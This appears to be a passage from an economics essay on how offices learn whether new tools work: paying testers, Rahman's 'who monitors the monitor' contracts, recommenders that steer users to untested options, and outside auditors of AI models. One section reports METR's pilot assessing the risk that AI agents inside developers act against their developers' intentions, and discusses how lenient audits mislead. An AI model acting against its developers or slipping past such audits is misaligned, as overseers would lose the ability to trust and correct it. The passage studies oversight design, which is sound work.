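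Letting junior members speak first follows the same logic. Suppose two junior workers each have a signal that is right 70% of the time and their manager has one that is right 80% of the time. If the manager speaks first, both juniors agree with her regardless of their own signals, and the group is right 80% of the time. If the juniors write down their views first, the manager should follow them when they agree and follow her own signal when they don't. The group is then right 82.6% of the time. The gain is small because the manager knows much more than either junior. Some courts vote in this order, so their judges evidently thought the practice worthwhile, but the custom alone is not enough to tell whether it improves their decisions.

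### Naming a tester, and paying her

When nobody has checked the tool, the right remedy depends on how much effort a check takes. For a group of N workers who will all hear the result, a check that takes effort c is worthwhile if

N × (gain to each worker) > c

From an even prior, a check that is right 70% of the time gains each worker 0.20, so the ten-worker office gains 2.0. There are three cases:

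- If c is below 0.20, naming a tester is enough. It ends the volunteer's dilemma, because a worker who knows that nobody else will run the test has a selfish reason to do it.
- If c is between 0.20 and 2.0, nobody will run the check unpaid, though the office would gain from it. If c is 0.5, for example, the tester needs at least 0.3 on top of her own gain. The other nine could pay that for about 0.03 each.
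- If c is above 2.0, the office should not buy the check, though a larger group might.

The gain shrinks as workers become more confident in the tool, because a test benefits each worker only by the amount its accuracy exceeds her confidence in the tool.

| Belief before the test | Gain to ten workers, test right 70% of the time | Gain to ten workers, test right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
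| 0.65 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.5 |

An office that is already optimistic should therefore pay for one good test rather than several people's quick impressions.

Rewarding early users is a looser version of the same remedy. It is the only one of these payments supported by a field experiment, although in Malawi the reward came with training. A firm that wants evidence should pay for reports of what happened, including failures, because a target for use alone can lead workers to repeat queries, as happened at the Chinese company.

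### Who checks the tester?

A tester can also save effort by not checking. If everyone is 80% sure that the tool is good, she can report that it is good without testing it and be right 80% of the time. Paying her by results, or reclaiming her fee if the tool fails, works only when the results arrive soon enough.

The economist David Rahman offered another answer in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his example, a manager hires a monitor to make sure that a worker works. If the worker always works, the monitor can report that all is well without looking. Rahman's solution is for the manager to secretly ask the worker to shirk now and then, and to reward the monitor for reporting it, which she can do only if she is watching.

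In the office, the manager could mix tools whose quality he already knows with the ones he wants tested. Suppose one assignment in ten uses a known tool, half of the known tools are good and half are bad, and the tester can't tell which assignments use them. She gets a bonus for each known tool she judges correctly. She is right 70% of the time if she checks and 50% if she guesses, so checking an assignment raises her expected bonus by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the full amount. If a check takes 0.04 of effort, in the same units as the bonus, a bonus of 2 is just enough to make her check every assignment.

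The manager pays an average of 0.14 per assignment, and the office gains 2.0 from each real one. He can use fewer plants if he raises the bonus in proportion, but the scheme fails if anyone tells the tester which assignments are plants. Rahman's theory covers when such a contract can work, but not whether an office could keep the secret in practice.

### Steering people towards an untested option

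Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, show how an adviser who sees everybody's results can get people to test things without paying them, by controlling what she tells them. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options, once each. An option gives everyone the same result, which nobody knows until somebody tries it.

In their example, option A is worth somewhere between −1 and 5 and option B somewhere between −5 and 5, with every value in each range equally likely. On average A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, so the first person takes A. If everyone can see the result, the second person tries B if A turned out to be worth less than 0, which happens one time in six, and otherwise nobody ever tries B.

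Now suppose that only the adviser sees the result, and she recommends B to the second person whenever A is worth less than 1. When he hears this recommendation, he knows only that A is worth between −1 and 1, so on average it is worth 0. B is also worth 0 on average, so he has no reason to refuse, and B gets tried one time in three.

The third person hears "try B" either when the second person has tried B and found it better, or when B is untested and A is worth a little more than 1. He can't tell which, and the chance that B has proved better makes up for the risk of being the first to test it. Under Kremer and colleagues' condition, the adviser can send him to B if A is worth up to 2.46. They give this limit as 3.23 and say the fourth person completes the search, but their condition implies that the search can take until the sixth.

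| Once this person has chosen | Chance that someone has tried B, results open | Chance that someone has tried B, adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 17% | 33% |
| Third | 17% | 58% |
| Fourth | 17% | 76% |
| Fifth | 17% | 91% |
| Sixth | 17% | 100% |

Everyone who comes later then gets the better option, worth 2.60 on average, compared with 2.25 if results are open and 2.00 if nobody learns anything. The adviser can do even better if people don't know their place in line. Each person is then as likely to benefit from earlier tests as to be the tester, and has no reason to object. In an office, though, most people know roughly when a tool arrived.

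Kremer and colleagues also conclude that an adviser with money to pay people for trying B should spend all of it on the second person. In the example, paying him 0.5 raises the chance that he tries B from one in three to one in two, which benefits everyone after him.

They mention that the co-founder of the navigation app Waze said the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. So a commercial service has used something like this method, but his remark doesn't show how well it worked or whether drivers would have minded.

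Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, asked how many unearned recommendations an adviser can make before people stop believing her. In their simplest example, the adviser first does her own research. If a tool is good, her research proves it with probability ρ, and if it is bad she finds nothing. She recommends a proven tool to everybody. She may also recommend an unproven one to some people, which Che and Hörner call spam. If people will use a tool only when they think it is good with probability at least k, and the prior π is below that, the largest share of people she can spam is

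(1 − k)ρπ / [k(1 − ρπ) − π(1 − ρ)]

Suppose k is 0.5, π is 0.45 and ρ is 0.2. The adviser can then recommend an unproven tool to 47% of the first users. Those who receive a recommendation think the tool is good with probability 0.5, so they are just willing to try it. If the tool is good, the chance that somebody has proved it by the time later users arrive rises from 20% to 58%. Recommending the unproven tool is worthwhile if the adviser gives later users more than about half as much weight as the first ones.

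Without any research, she could not spam anybody, because people would know she had no evidence. Better research makes her more believable but also makes spam less necessary. If ρ were 0.4, she could spam 64% of users, but she would have no reason to, since her research would already find enough of the good tools.

In the full model, people arrive continuously and the adviser keeps learning. She should start with very few unearned recommendations, increase them as it becomes more plausible that she has learned something, and stop when the lack of good news makes her pessimistic. Che and Hörner warn against starting aggressively, citing LinkedIn, which paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit over repeated emails inviting people to join its users' networks.

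### The objection to withholding information

Both schemes work only because people don't know what the adviser knows. In the Kremer example, the second person sometimes takes B when A is worth between 0 and 1, a choice he would refuse if he saw the results. On average he gets 2.00, compared with 2.08 if results were open. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, describes such systems as better for everyone collectively, even when they put more strain on some individuals.

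The strain may be acceptable when the loss is ten minutes in traffic, but it is much harder to defend when a firm steers a lawyer or a nurse towards a tool that it privately doubts. The method also requires a great deal of trust in the adviser. *Controlled Social Learning* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who spends resources to change what people privately learn. She may want them to choose correctly, or to choose what she prefers. Users who see only the recommendations would struggle to tell which she wants.

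Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since colleagues can compare results over lunch. Even in theory, it isn't always the best policy. According to Microsoft's *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Hörner, full transparency may be best if the adviser doesn't know how burdensome it is for people to try the product, or if people can choose when to ask for a recommendation.

An office can often avoid the problem by openly paying someone to try the untested option. In the Kremer example, if everyone sees that A is worth more than 0, the firm can pay the second person whatever he expects to lose by trying B. This costs 2.08 on average and each later person gains 0.35, so it is worthwhile if more than six people come after him. In an office of ten, eight people come after him. Secrecy makes more sense for a platform that can't easily pay its users than for an employer who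 already pays his staff.

### An outside evaluator

Many offices use the same tool, so one good test could serve all of them. Suppose a thorough test costs 50 and is worth 2 to each ten-worker office. No office would buy it alone, but it is worthwhile once more than 25 offices will use the result. But if the result is open to all, each office would prefer the others to pay, as Bob and Sally did with their radio station.

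Outside evaluation of AI has grown quickly in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It also said whether the companies had removed anything that mattered to its conclusions.

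METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on the dangers of AI that automates research. It published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences, and promised another update if the final public report changed in ways that affected its opinions. This gives readers some way to check METR's work.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the US government in December to hire external safety auditors by the 31st. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

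Having developers pay for audits avoids free-riding among users, and a developer can also give an auditor access that no customer could. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Suppose an honest test is right 95% of the time, so that a pass raises users' belief that the tool can be trusted from 0.50 to 0.95. If the auditor passes half the bad tools that an honest test would fail, a pass raises their belief only to 0.64. A fail is still strong evidence, lowering it to 0.10. Users who don't know about the leniency will still treat a pass as 95% reliable, and if that stops them from checking the tool themselves, the audit is worse than none.

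Public funding would stop the developer from influencing who does the test, but the government would then have to choose the auditor and taxpayers would have to pay. Rahman's method could help whether the developer or the public pays. A regulator could have a developer hide a known flaw in some of the models it submits and pay the auditor more for finding it, as long as the developer kept the flaw secret from the auditor.

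### Does a published verdict make users stop looking?

A public test report often should replace users' own checks, because there is no point in repeating a good test unless those checks would have added something. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) models people who receive a free public report and can then gather private information, which takes effort. If they don't care what others do, each extra unit of public information replaces exactly one unit that they would have gathered, so they save effort but are no better informed. If they want to act alike, as people do when they share a file format, the report replaces more information than it adds, and they end up knowing less.

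Ui measures what each person knows, but the pattern of mistakes also changes, as it did between the silent office and the talkative one. If everyone follows a verdict that is right 95% of the time, then one time in twenty every office that uses the tool is wrong at the same time.

A judgment based on little evidence can even stop the trials that would have corrected it. Kremer and colleagues describe an Israeli court order that made the government reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. There were far too few cases for the results to be statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad. The operation virtually stopped in Israel, so the hospitals could produce hardly any new evidence about their quality.

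A verdict on one question may also discourage people from asking another. METR's pilot covered one month and concerned risks inside AI companies, so a law firm can't use it to judge whether a model invents citations. Even a relevant test may cover different tasks from a worker's own. If a tool passes a test that is right 95% of the time, but performs alike on the tested task and her own task only half the time, her belief that it suits her work rises from 0.50 to 0.725. At that level, a check of her own that is right 70% of the time is no longer worth any effort. An evaluator who lists the tasks it tested shows her where the verdict doesn't apply and where a better check would still be worthwhile.
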